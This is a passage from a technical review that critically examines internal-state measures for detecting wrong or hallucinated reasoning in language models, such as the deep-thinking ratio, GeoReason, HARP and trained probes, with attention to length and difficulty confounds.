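A larger problem is that the bins seem to mix questions, and Chen and colleagues describe no adjustment for difficulty. A year of AIME has 30 questions, so 25 responses to each would put 150 of the 750 responses in each bin. Suppose a model always gets an easy question right, with ratios near 19%, and always gets a hard one wrong, with ratios near 14%. The pooled correlation would be perfect, but the ratio would not help distinguish a sound attempt at either question from a bad one.

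*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares the length of each response with the average length of correct responses to the same question. Length made little difference on easy questions and the hardest ones. On questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest for responses near or slightly below that average, and it fell for much shorter or longer ones. A similar comparison is missing for the deep-thinking ratio, and it would show how much of the ratio's correlation with accuracy holds among responses to the same question.

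Chen and colleagues provide some evidence from comparing responses to the same question. They sampled 48 responses to each question, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote among those. With the larger GPT-OSS model on its medium setting, this scored 94.7% on AIME 2025, while a vote among all 48 scored 92.7%. On HMMT, both methods scored 80.0%. A smaller Qwen model improved by 0 to 3.4 points on the four benchmarks. These gains are small, since one AIME question is worth 3.3 points, but each is an average over ten trials. In a separate comparison in the paper, the same vote among all 48 scored 90.0% on AIME 2025 instead of 92.7%. This 2.7-point difference is larger than the 2-point gain from voting among only half the responses.

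The vote is also poor evidence about errors in reasoning, because the researchers computed each ratio from the first 50 tokens of a response. In the responses they print, the model has only started restating the problem by then. A score based on those tokens cannot detect a mistake that the model makes thousands of tokens later, though it may reflect something useful about how the model starts. Computing the ratio from the whole response worked about equally well on AIME 2025 (94.0%). The method halves the computation because it abandons half the responses after 50 tokens, and any other rule that did so would save as much.

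### Longer traces have lower ratios

GPT-OSS models allow an unusually clean comparison because the same weights can run at different reasoning settings, with only the system prompt changed. Raising the setting made the 120-billion-parameter model more accurate but lowered its deep-thinking ratio. Within each setting, however, the researchers found that a higher ratio went with better answers.

They suggest that at higher settings the model spreads its work over more tokens, so each token needs less revision. Writing out 17 × 24 as small sums, as in the earlier example, would have this effect. They also point out that the number of tokens is the denominator of the ratio, and conclude that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings.

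The same caution applies to two traces at the same setting. Chen and colleagues print parts of two responses to an AIME geometry problem, both from the larger model at the medium setting. The correct response has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. Multiplying length by ratio gives about 710 deep-thinking tokens in the correct response and about 3,850 in the wrong one. The wrong response therefore contained more than five times as much deep thinking by their definition, and an even larger amount of text that settled early.

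Repetition could produce some of that early-settling text. In another GPT-OSS response, Chen and colleagues noticed that the answer "13" settled in earlier layers after its first appearance. A model that keeps returning to the same steps for 20,000 tokens will repeat many numbers and phrases, which will tend to lower its ratio. The lower ratio would be a real sign of trouble, but a reader could also see the repetition in the text. The wrong geometry response is not hallucinated reasoning anyway, since the model wrote at the end that it would output a placeholder and answered 207 instead of 293.

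### Correcting for length

The effect of length on internal measures can be large enough to reverse a result. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show this for a different quantity, the directness of the path that the hidden state takes from token to token at a fixed layer. Directness is the straight-line distance between the start and end of the path, divided by the length of the path:

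$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0\rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

Longer paths tend to be less direct simply because they are longer. Someone who takes 100 one-metre steps in random directions typically ends up about 10 metres from the start, for a directness of 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the distance is about 100 metres and the directness is 0.01, even though the steps are no more random than before.

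Gjølbye and colleagues correlated directness with question difficulty, which they estimated from how often 32 models solved each question. They recorded hidden states from six reasoning models and their ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts on 1,500 questions. On competitive programming problems, the median correlation for the reasoning models was −0.73, so their paths looked less direct on harder problems. To correct for trace length, the researchers fitted a line predicting directness from the logarithm of length, then correlated difficulty with the differences between the actual and predicted values. After this correction, the median was +0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.04 for the ordinary models.

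The corrected effect was weaker on other tasks. On mathematics, the medians were +0.05 for reasoning models and −0.11 for ordinary ones. On logic puzzles that ask whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, they were +0.26 and +0.24, so training for reasoning made almost no difference there.

The results also depend on how trace length is corrected for. When Gjølbye and colleagues compared traces within bands of similar length instead of fitting a line, the ranking of models by corrected correlation tended to reverse (the rank correlation between the two methods was −0.62). The gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming problems remained under all four corrections they tried, but its size varied.

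These findings don't directly contradict Chen and colleagues, because they concern directness and difficulty rather than late-layer depth and correctness. Gjølbye and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure does not directly capture reasoning quality. But the deep-thinking ratio also depends on length, and Chen and colleagues report no version with length removed. Comparing responses of similar length to the same question would show whether depth carries any information beyond length. If it doesn't, the ratio could still be somewhat useful, since a trace may grow long because its reasoning has gone wrong, but that usefulness would come from length, which anyone can measure by counting tokens.

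### Which tokens count as deep

If late revision reflects hard thinking, it should occur at the tokens where thinking is needed. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with one GPT-OSS answer in which words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while the results after "+" and "=" settled late.

Yauw and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a larger sample. They ran three DeepSeek distillations on 200 problems in each of four subjects, using the same 0.5 threshold and the same 15% of layers. Deep tokens made up 46% to 76% of the models' output, and the most common ones were spaces, punctuation and words such as "the". Yauw and colleagues conclude that the measure classifies too many tokens as deep to be informative by itself.

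Their stricter settling rule explains some of the difference, since it can only add deep tokens. They also rescale the hidden states before applying the output matrix, a step missing from Chen and colleagues' formula. Their models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, while the ratios of 14% and 19% in the geometry example came from a much larger model. Still, if punctuation can dominate the count, a change in writing style, such as shorter sentences with more full stops, could move the ratio as much as a change in reasoning.

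Yauw and colleagues try to make up for the measure's weakness by combining it with another one. They look for tokens whose hidden states show an unusually strong statistical dependence on the correct answer. These turn out to be words such as "So", "Wait" and "First". Between 63% and 94% of them were also deep tokens, depending on the model and subject. The highest figure is impressive, but deep tokens are so common that many of these words would be deep by chance. The lowest figure, for the Llama-based model on programming, is within the 46% to 76% range for tokens in general. The analysis also does not show whether a trace with more deep tokens is more likely to be right.

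### Stable activations and wrong answers

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, did correlate a depth score with correctness, and found almost nothing. On 500 problems from GSM8K, the correlation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 0.03. This looks like strong evidence against Chen and colleagues until one works through the score, which uses the size of the activations in each layer instead of JSD:

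- The share of layers whose activations are larger than those of the median layer has a weight of 0.4. About half of all layers exceed the median by definition.
- The share of layers where the size changes most has a weight of 0.3. The cutoff is the top quarter of changes, so this share is always about a quarter, and the model had exactly seven such layers out of 28.
- The spread of sizes across layers, also with a weight of 0.3, is the only part free to vary much.

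Over 90% of the answers had depth scores within 0.01 of each other. The formula alone would make the scores nearly constant, though Sahoo and colleagues take the narrow range as evidence that the model uses the same depth however hard the problem is. Scores that vary so little cannot correlate strongly with anything in a useful way, so the correlation of 0.03 is weak evidence about depth. The model is also an ordinary one trained for mathematics, which does not write the long traces of a reasoning model.

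For the more useful result, Sahoo and colleagues ran each problem twice and measured how similar the activations were between runs. They call a wrong answer with stable activations a silent failure, and 44 of 500 cases (8.8%) were silent failures.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable activations | 56 | 44 | 56% |
| Unstable activations | 249 | 151 | 62% |

Stable answers were correct slightly less often than unstable ones. Consistency between runs shows that the model has a settled approach to a problem, but that approach may be a bad one.

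Even this evidence is uncertain, because some of the paper's statistics conflict. Sahoo and colleagues report that fidelity, a combined score that includes stability, averages 0.79 for right answers and 0.56 for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78. But they also report a correlation of −0.21 between fidelity and correctness, which must be positive if right answers have the higher average. They attribute the negative sign to a classification threshold, but a threshold would not affect a correlation with the continuous score.

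### Depth as a merit and as a fault

Sun and colleagues treat an extreme Reasoning Score in a single step as a sign of misguided checking, while Chen and colleagues treat a high deep-thinking ratio over a whole trace as a sign of success. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different amounts of text and the ratio ignores how far a prediction moved once it has passed the threshold. A bad trace could contain one step in which the late layers changed nearly everything and still have a lower ratio than a good trace with many moderately deep tokens.

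Accuracy may also rise with depth up to a point and then fall. Five bins would hardly reveal this. If their accuracies were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 75%, the correlation would still be 0.92, despite the drop in the deepest bin. And since extremely deep steps may be rare, even the deepest fifth of traces could consist mostly of text with ordinary depth.

The measures also use different layers. In the 28-layer distillation, the Reasoning Score starts at layer 14, while the deep-thinking ratio counts only tokens whose predictions settle at layer 24 or later. A prediction that changes completely between layers 20 and 22 therefore raises the Reasoning Score but not the ratio.

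The choice of distance can reverse the result. On AIME 2025, with the larger GPT-OSS model at medium reasoning effort, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.869 using JSD and −0.698 using KL divergence. They attribute the reversal to KL's asymmetry and numerical instability. But they also kept the threshold at 0.5, although KL has no upper limit and JSD does, so the threshold may explain part of the reversal. If Sun and colleagues' code does reverse the KL terms, as their published scores suggest, the two groups could disagree about depth partly because they measure different distances.

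The results for whole traces are harder to reconcile. In Sun and colleagues' RHD, greater depth counted against the 14B distillation's traces on multi-hop questions, while Chen and colleagues found a positive correlation between depth and correctness for all eight variants on GPQA-Diamond. The two studies used different subjects and models. Sun and colleagues also compared right and wrong traces of the same questions, whereas Chen and colleagues let question difficulty vary.

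Chen and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues' work but do not compare the two scores. ReTruthQA would be a good dataset for that comparison. If correct traces still had higher ratios than wrong traces of similar length, and steps with extreme Reasoning Scores were still wrong more often than other steps, both groups would be right about different parts of a trace. If correct traces no longer had higher ratios, the correlation of 0.687 would mostly reflect question difficulty and trace length.

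## Measures of attention and movement between steps

The Reasoning Score and the deep-thinking ratio both measure tokens one at a time and then average the results, which loses the connections between steps. In the leap-year trace, line 4 relies again on the false rule from line 1. The model's attention might show this even if no single token looked unusual. Another approach is to measure how far the hidden states move from one step to the next.

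The same trace is a hard case for both approaches. If the model never learned the exception for century years, it may process the false rule exactly as it would a true one and may give the same answer every time.

### Attention between the reasoning and the answer

An answer normally depends heavily on the reasoning before it, so strong attention to that reasoning is not in itself a sign of error. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three DeepSeek distillations, using 100 mathematics problems and 100 general requests for each. Answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning, but more to the rest of the answer. As the model wrote its answer, the focus of some attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) moved through the reasoning from start to finish, often stopping near words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The answer also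 depended on key reasoning tokens, since changing their activations could change it.

A wrong answer can depend on its reasoning in the same way as a correct one. The "29" in line 5 of the leap-year trace has to draw on line 3, just as the "28" in a correct trace would draw on the corresponding line. Attention can show where the number came from, but not whether it was right. If the model states the false rule once and then follows it, there may be nothing unusual to detect. The empty check in line 4 is a better target for detection, although a sound check would also have to attend to the rule.

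Attention scores also depend on which heads are measured. In the 7B distillation, the heads with the most attention from answer to reasoning were mainly in layers 14 to 22, whereas the attention score in the RHD detector from Sun and colleagues uses layers 1 to 13. Zhang and colleagues found that some early heads spread their attention almost evenly over tokens such as punctuation. In these heads, a long passage receives more attention just because it is long.

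### A path through the hidden states

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, treat a trace as a path through the model's hidden states. They expect sound reasoning to move in regular ways and the first error to appear as a sudden departure. Their method, GeoReason, represents each step as one vector by averaging the last-layer hidden states of all its tokens.

Much of the variation between these vectors reflects the topic or the wording, so the method looks for directions in which wrong steps stand out. It first subtracts the average of the trace's correct steps from every vector and divides by their spread. It then computes

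$$M = (\mu_1-\mu_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top + C_1 - \alpha C_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ and $C_0$ are the mean and covariance of the correct steps, and $\mu_1$ and $C_1$ are those of the first errors (later wrong steps also count, with a weight of a quarter). In the experiments, $\alpha$ is 1. The 16 directions in which $M$ is largest become the new coordinates. This technique is a form of contrastive principal component analysis.

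Suppose that correct and wrong steps have the same mean along one direction and a variance of 9 each, so the direction scores 0 + 9 − 9 = 0. Along a second direction, the means differ by 3, and the variance is 1 for correct steps and 2 for wrong ones, so it scores 3² + 2 − 1 = 10. The contrastive version would rank the second direction higher, whereas ordinary principal component analysis would rank the first higher because the steps vary more along it.

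In the new coordinates, each step has a position $z_t$, a move $\Delta z_t = z_t - z_{t-1}$, and a change in the move, $\Delta^2 z_t = \Delta z_t - \Delta z_{t-1}$. Call the three together $\phi_t$. The transport cost is the average squared distance between $\phi_t$ and the corresponding values $Y$ for correct steps. With equal weights,

$$S(t) = \mathbb{E}_Y\lVert \phi_t - Y\rVert^2 = \lVert \phi_t - \mu_Y\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

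The name comes from optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Here there is nothing to optimise, because a single point can spread out over a cloud in only one way. The cost is just the squared distance from the average correct step plus a constant. (The detector doesn't use this cost directly. It gives a small neural network seven features that summarise the same quantities.)

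The table shows an invented one-coordinate path for which the average correct step is zero throughout. The first two positions are 0 and 0.1, and the costs leave out the constant.

| Step | Position | Move | Change in move | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, correct | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| 4, first error | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 12.41 |
| 5, builds on the error | 2.1 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 8.03 |
| 6, builds on the error | 2.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 4.05 |
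| 7, corrects the error | 0 | −2.0 | −1.9 | 7.61 |

The error in step 4 is easy to find here. But the correction in step 7 is a larger move than step 6, which was still wrong, because returning to the normal region also requires a large move. A correct trace that changes its approach could cause a false alarm for the same reason.

If step 4 had been at 0.1, its cost would have been 0.06, and the method could not have distinguished it from step 3. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that no detector based only on geometry can be guaranteed to locate an error that leaves the hidden states indistinguishable from correct ones.

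Another problem is that the leap-year trace has no correct steps to average, because its first line is false and the method labels every step after the first error as wrong.

### How many correct steps come first

For traces in which the first error does stand out, Alvarez and Baheri prove a lower bound on the chance of finding it. If $\tau$ is the first wrong step and $\hat\tau$ is the detector's estimate, the bound has the form

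$$P(\hat\tau=\tau) \ge 1 - \varepsilon - \beta - (\tau-1)\,q.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the estimated costs are too inaccurate, $\beta$ is the chance that the error doesn't stand out by the required margin, and $q$ is an upper limit on the chance that a correct step causes a false alarm.

The last term grows with the number of correct steps before the error. If each correct step independently has a 0.5% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm before the error is 4% for an error at step 10 and 63% for an error at step 200. A detector that works on a ten-step solution to a school problem could therefore be almost useless on a long reasoning trace, even if it judged each step just as well.

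### The teacher and the student

The method requires labels showing which steps are correct, so Alvarez and Baheri train two detectors, a teacher and a student. The teacher uses the step labels of the trace it evaluates, so it can't be used in practice. The student is a neural network that processes the sequence of raw hidden states in both directions. It is trained on step labels and the teacher's scores but needs neither afterwards. Because it processes the whole trace, it can only evaluate a finished one.

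Alvarez and Baheri describe the teacher as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states. But its access to labels would give it an AUROC above chance even if the hidden states contained no signal. Suppose all the steps in a trace are independent draws from the same distribution, and someone randomly labels four of them correct and the rest wrong. Each "correct" step pulls the average of the four towards itself, so its expected squared distance from that average is 0.75 times the variance, compared with 1.25 times for the other steps. With 16 independent, normally distributed coordinates of equal variance, distance from the average would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.84. With ten "correct" steps, the AUROC would still be 0.65. Running the teacher with shuffled labels would show how much of its performance comes from this effect.

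The experiments used four datasets. ProcessBench and PRM800K contain mathematical solutions with a label for each step, HaluEval contains generated hallucinations, and TruthfulQA tests factual truthfulness. Each cell gives the AUROC for individual steps, followed by the accuracy in finding the first error.

| Detector | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.910, 68.7% | 0.985, 88.4% | 0.940, 68.7% | 0.960, 93.2% |
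| Student | 0.750, 34.4% | 0.998, 92.9% | 0.884, 78.6% | 0.965, 96.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.678, 24.4% | 0.913, 68.8% | 0.786, 68.7% | 0.900, 89.3% |
| Token entropy | 0.571, 46.3% | 0.545, 43.8% | 0.508, 42.3% | 0.644, 68.5% |
| Attention (LLM-Check) | 0.619, 43.8% | 0.480, 49.2% | 0.557, 49.8% | 0.698, 50.0% |

On ProcessBench, the student had a better AUROC than simple token entropy but found the first error much less often. One possible reason is that the accuracy figure seems to include traces without errors, where a detector is right if it raises no alarm. A detector that rarely raises alarms could do fairly well without finding many errors. On the other three datasets, the student was better than the teacher at finding the first error, so the teacher isn't an upper bound in practice.

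An AUROC of 0.998 on PRM800K is suspiciously high, given how often human and rollout labels disagree about which steps are wrong. GeoReason's student may be relying on a step's position. Every step after the first error counts as wrong, so wrong steps come later on average, and hidden states carry information about position. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that different steps of a solution occupy different regions of the hidden-state space, and that these regions become easier to separate in deeper layers. GeoReason uses the deepest layer. Its student also has information about how much of the trace is left, which would help if traces tended to end soon after the first error. A baseline that used only the step's number and the number of remaining steps would test this.

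In Alvarez and Baheri's picture of the contrastive space, 83.9% of first errors lay outside one standard deviation of the correct steps, compared with 41.1% of later wrong steps. But if the picture is two-dimensional and the correct steps are normally distributed, about 61% of the correct steps would also lie outside that boundary. The later wrong steps may therefore look like correct ones. That would fit a brief jump at the first error, but it would also mean that a reader who started partway through the trace, after that error, would find nothing unusual.

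The experiments used three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, none of which was a reasoning model. The traces seem to have come with the datasets, so the hidden states show how a model processes errors in text it did not generate.

### Transfer to other data and models

Alvarez and Baheri also trained both detectors on three of the datasets and tested them on the fourth. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those from the first experiment.

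| Test dataset | Teacher, seen in training | Teacher, not seen | Student, seen in training | Student, not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.910 | 0.592 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| PRM800K | 0.985 | 0.690 | 0.998 | 0.513 |
| HaluEval | 0.940 | 0.867 | 0.884 | 0.583 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.960 | 0.913 | 0.965 | 0.514 |

The student's accuracy at finding the first error on PRM800K fell from 92.9% to 9.7%. Alvarez and Baheri conclude that the geometric signal transfers and that the difficulty is recovering it without labels. The teacher's results on HaluEval and TruthfulQA support this, but on the two mathematical datasets, which are the most like reasoning traces, even the teacher lost about 0.3.

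They also trained the detectors on one model's hidden states and tested them on another's. The teacher's AUROC stayed between 0.901 and 0.917. The student's was between 0.935 and 0.939 on the model it was trained on, but between 0.334 and 0.585 on the others. This is unsurprising because each model has its own coordinates, so a number in a Qwen vector has no particular relation to the number at the same position in a Llama vector. The teacher partly avoids this problem by using labels to centre each new trace. The drop between datasets is more worrying, since someone could train a new student for every model but could not anticipate every kind of question.

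### Recognising the question instead of the error

Other studies use the shape of the path to predict whether the final answer will be correct. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), a simple classifier reached AUROCs of 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90 on full responses from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It reached 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84 using only the first 64 tokens, before most mistakes occur.

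The researchers repeatedly split their 86 questions, training the classifier on 80% and testing it on the rest, so it could not have memorised the test questions. It could still have relied on recognising hard questions, since for most questions the three responses were either all right or all wrong. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) raises this concern about predictors trained across questions, which may learn a question's difficulty instead of the quality of an attempt. Its method compares successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same question, at corresponding phases of the reasoning.

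Short steps could also explain large moves. As with the Reasoning Score, an average over few tokens varies more than an average over many, so a trace with many short interjections would appear to move more even if its reasoning was just as steady.

### HARP and the directions that barely affect the next word

*HARP* also looks for errors in certain directions of the hidden state, but it chooses those directions without labels. It decomposes the output matrix into directions ranked by how strongly they influence next-word scores, and keeps roughly the weakest 5%, which it calls the "reasoning subspace". A small trained network then scores each token from its components in those directions, and the highest token score becomes the answer's score.

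These directions complement the logit lens, which can only detect what affects the next word. Despite the name, the method does not establish that they carry reasoning. A direction that barely affects the next word might carry intermediate reasoning, but it might equally carry information about the topic or how familiar the question is. The choice of directions did affect detection. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, HARP reached an AUROC of 0.840 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.676 for randomly chosen directions.

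HARP's best-known result is an AUROC of 0.928 on TriviaQA, where answers are often only one or two tokens long. The models were ordinary ones that did not write long reasoning traces, and perplexity alone reached 0.831 with the same Qwen model. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether HARP can find a false step among hundreds of sound ones.

The split between training and test data also favours detectors that recognise unfamiliar questions. HARP sampled ten answers to each question and trained only on questions the model got right at least once. The test set contained a quarter of those questions, plus all the questions the model never got right. A detector could score well by flagging every question in the second group, whatever the model answered.

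### Errors that a model repeats every time

HARP's training data also excluded errors that a model made in every attempt at a question, because it included only questions the model had answered correctly at least once. The error in the leap-year trace may be of this kind. Such errors could appear only in the test set, and the results don't separate them from other errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, did separate them. They sampled 15 answers to each trivia or science question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's standard answer. They then compared detectors on these errors and on errors that varied between samples. These are the ranges of AUROC across four ordinary language models and two datasets:

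| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy compares repeated answers, so it misses errors that the model repeats every time. The probes also did worse on these self-consistent errors, but stayed well above chance. Hidden states can therefore carry some signal of a repeated error, at least in short answers, although question difficulty may account for part of that signal. These results don't show whether the signal persists in a long argument, where most steps follow correctly from the false one.

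Visible hesitation may account for some of what movement measures detect in long traces. Gjølbye and colleagues used language models to annotate the sentences in their traces. They found that a stronger link between difficulty and the shape of the path, after correcting for length, was associated with changes of strategy and remarks about uncertainty. A model that applies the false leap-year rule without hesitating would not change strategy or remark on uncertainty.

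Self-consistent errors also did not become rarer in larger models, whereas errors that varied between samples did. But self-consistent errors were often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer and trained a probe on that model's hidden states. On science questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B detected self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B with an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself. The larger model may have known more of the answers, and this is the knowledge a model lacks when it has never learned that century years can be exceptions.

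## Probes trained to recognise wrong reasoning

Most of the measures so far assume what bad reasoning looks like inside a model, such as late changes of prediction or sudden jumps in the hidden state. With a probe, researchers only have to label examples, and training finds whatever separates the labelled groups, which may be trace length instead of the quality of the reasoning. What a probe learns depends mainly on the hidden states it receives and the label it is trained to predict.

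### From a step to a vector

A step has many tokens, and each token has a hidden state at every layer, but a simple probe needs a single vector. One solution is to use only the step's last token, which can attend to everything before it. Subhnil and colleagues used one token per step, from layers 23 and 24 of two Qwen3 models, after testing a probe on each layer. However, in about half of their traces, the token they used for the final step was mistakenly taken from an earlier step.

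The alternative is pooling, which combines the hidden states of all the tokens in a step. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-8B. Their probe achieved an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.604 when it pooled tokens within a step and 0.580 when it worked on tokens separately, while a simple linear probe achieved 0.509. Random guessing scores the share of target cases on this measure instead of 0.5, so these figures are not comparable with AUROCs. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for two of the process reward models that Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues list as alternatives.

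Training then adjusts the probe to minimise a loss such as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,w\,y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right example and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_i$ is the probe's estimate that it is right. The weight $w$ compensates for unequal groups. If most examples are right, a $w$ below 1 makes it less rewarding to predict "right" every time.

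All attempts at the same question have to go into the same set, either training or test. Suppose a model attempts the leap-year question 20 times and always wrongly answers 29. If 15 attempts go into training and five into testing, the probe can get all five right by learning that traces about February 1900 are wrong. Splitting by question prevents this memorising, but the probe can still learn that the model usually gets calendar questions or long competition problems wrong.

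### One trace under four labels

Take again the model that solves 3 − 2(x − 4) = 5. It makes a sign error, gets x = −5, finds that −5 doesn't satisfy the equation, and then corrects the sign and gets x = 3. Researchers have trained probes on at least four kinds of correctness label, and each describes this trace differently:

| Training label | Sign error | x = −5 | Failed check | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
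| Is the intermediate answer right? | No answer yet | Wrong | No answer | Right |
| Is the final answer right? (copied to every step) | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Does this step introduce an error? | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Is the reasoning so far in a bad state? | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

A probe trained on the final answer therefore learns to score the sign error well, at least if traces like this one usually reach the correct answer. The bottom two rows differ at the failed check because that step is valid but the argument still contains an uncorrected mistake.

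### Probes on intermediate answers

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the intermediate answers in a reasoning model's traces. They split each trace into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each chunk and compare it with the known solution. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk.

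They trained a separate probe for each combination of six reasoning models and four datasets, using up to 1,000 questions per dataset and testing on different questions. Of the 24 probes they selected, 15 were linear. They favoured small probes among the ten most accurate, so this shows that a linear probe was usually about as accurate as a more complicated one.

The results include calibration, which is how well a probe's estimates match actual frequencies. If a calibrated probe gives 100 answers a score of 0.7, about 70 of them are right. The expected calibration error sorts the estimates into bins and averages the mismatch:

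$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|,$$

where bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, $\text{conf}_b$ is their average estimate and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are right. Good calibration doesn't imply good detection. If 77% of answers are right, a probe that gives every answer 0.77 has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

The table gives the AUROC and then the calibration error for probes on the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation based on Llama. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

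| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2025 | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.67, 0.07 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | – | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | – |

Probes trained on school mathematics and probes trained on competition mathematics transferred well to each other's questions. On AIME, which is much harder, the transferred probes still ranked answers fairly well, but their estimates were badly off. About 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right on the MATH training questions and only 35% on AIME, so a probe that had learned the success rate on MATH would greatly overestimate how often the AIME answers were right.

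Zhang and colleagues summarise the results as AUROCs above 0.7 and calibration errors below 0.1 when training and test questions come from the same dataset. This summary is slightly generous, since the probe for this model had an AUROC of 0.67 on KnowLogic, and three of the 24 probes had calibration errors of 0.13 or 0.14. Their highest AUROC, over 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter distillation on AIME, is based on 104 chunks from 25 questions.

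Accuracy can be even more misleading. The probe for QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, was 83% accurate on GSM8K and accepted 99% of the right answers. But its macro F1, which weights right and wrong answers equally, was only 0.49. The probe accepted nearly all the wrong answers too, and its accuracy was high mostly because the model was usually right.

The researchers could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and 69% halfway, and it peaked at 79%. They interpret this as evidence that the model's activations contain information about whether future answers will be correct. Question difficulty could explain the early part of the signal, as it could for the classifier that needed only the first 64 tokens of a response. Comparing right and wrong answers within one trace, such as −5 and 3 in the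 algebra example, would control for difficulty.

Probes performed much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model, than on the reasoning model of the same size. The researchers suggest that training on long traces strengthened the signal. However, the reasoning model's probe also had far more training data, because that model produced about six examples per question while the ordinary model produced one.

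### Stopping when an answer looks right

A probe on intermediate answers has an obvious use, since reasoning models often continue for a long time after reaching the right answer. Zhang and colleagues ended each trace at the first answer whose estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold. They tested this on MATH with the 8B distillation:

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | 0 |
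| Stop above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | about 24% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the probe gave 87.4%, compared with roughly 82.5% for a rule that stopped after a fixed number of answers and used about as many tokens. The probe was therefore a better guide to when to stop than the number of answers.

This is weaker evidence that the probe can identify persuasive errors, because stopping early on one usually doesn't reduce accuracy. In the leap-year trace, the model writes 29 in line 3 and again in line 5, so wrongly accepting the first 29 doesn't change the final answer. Early stopping reduces accuracy only when the probe accepts a wrong answer that the model would later have corrected. A probe could therefore be useless on errors the model never corrects and still produce the same table.

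### Copying the final answer to every step

Labelling intermediate answers requires a second model to find them. It is cheaper to check only the final answer and give its label to every step, as Subhnil and colleagues did for what they call the confidence probe. They prove what such training teaches in the ideal case. If $Y$ is 1 when the final answer is right, the best possible output at step $t$ is

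$$g^*(h_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h_{1:t}],$$

the average outcome of all prefixes that have the same hidden states. Suppose 1,000 prefixes look identical to the probe and 700 of them end well. The best it can do is give each of them 0.7, regardless of whether the latest step is valid. The label therefore teaches the chance of success, which is close to what rollouts measure, and not whether the argument is sound.

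The probe's AUROC for final answers was 0.81 on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, only 0.03 to 0.04 above a classifier that used features of the text. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports similarly small gains from adding hidden states to a strong baseline.

A wrong trace counts as missed if the probe gave it a final score of at least 0.5. On the 8B model, the probe missed 47% of near misses, which are wrong traces from which rollouts could still reach the right answer at every point tested. It missed 81% of traces that became unrecoverable partway through, and 80% of those from which rollouts almost never succeeded even at the start. Unrecoverable traces are closest to Sun and colleagues' definition of a hallucinated trace, so the probe did worst on the traces that matter most for detecting hallucinated reasoning.

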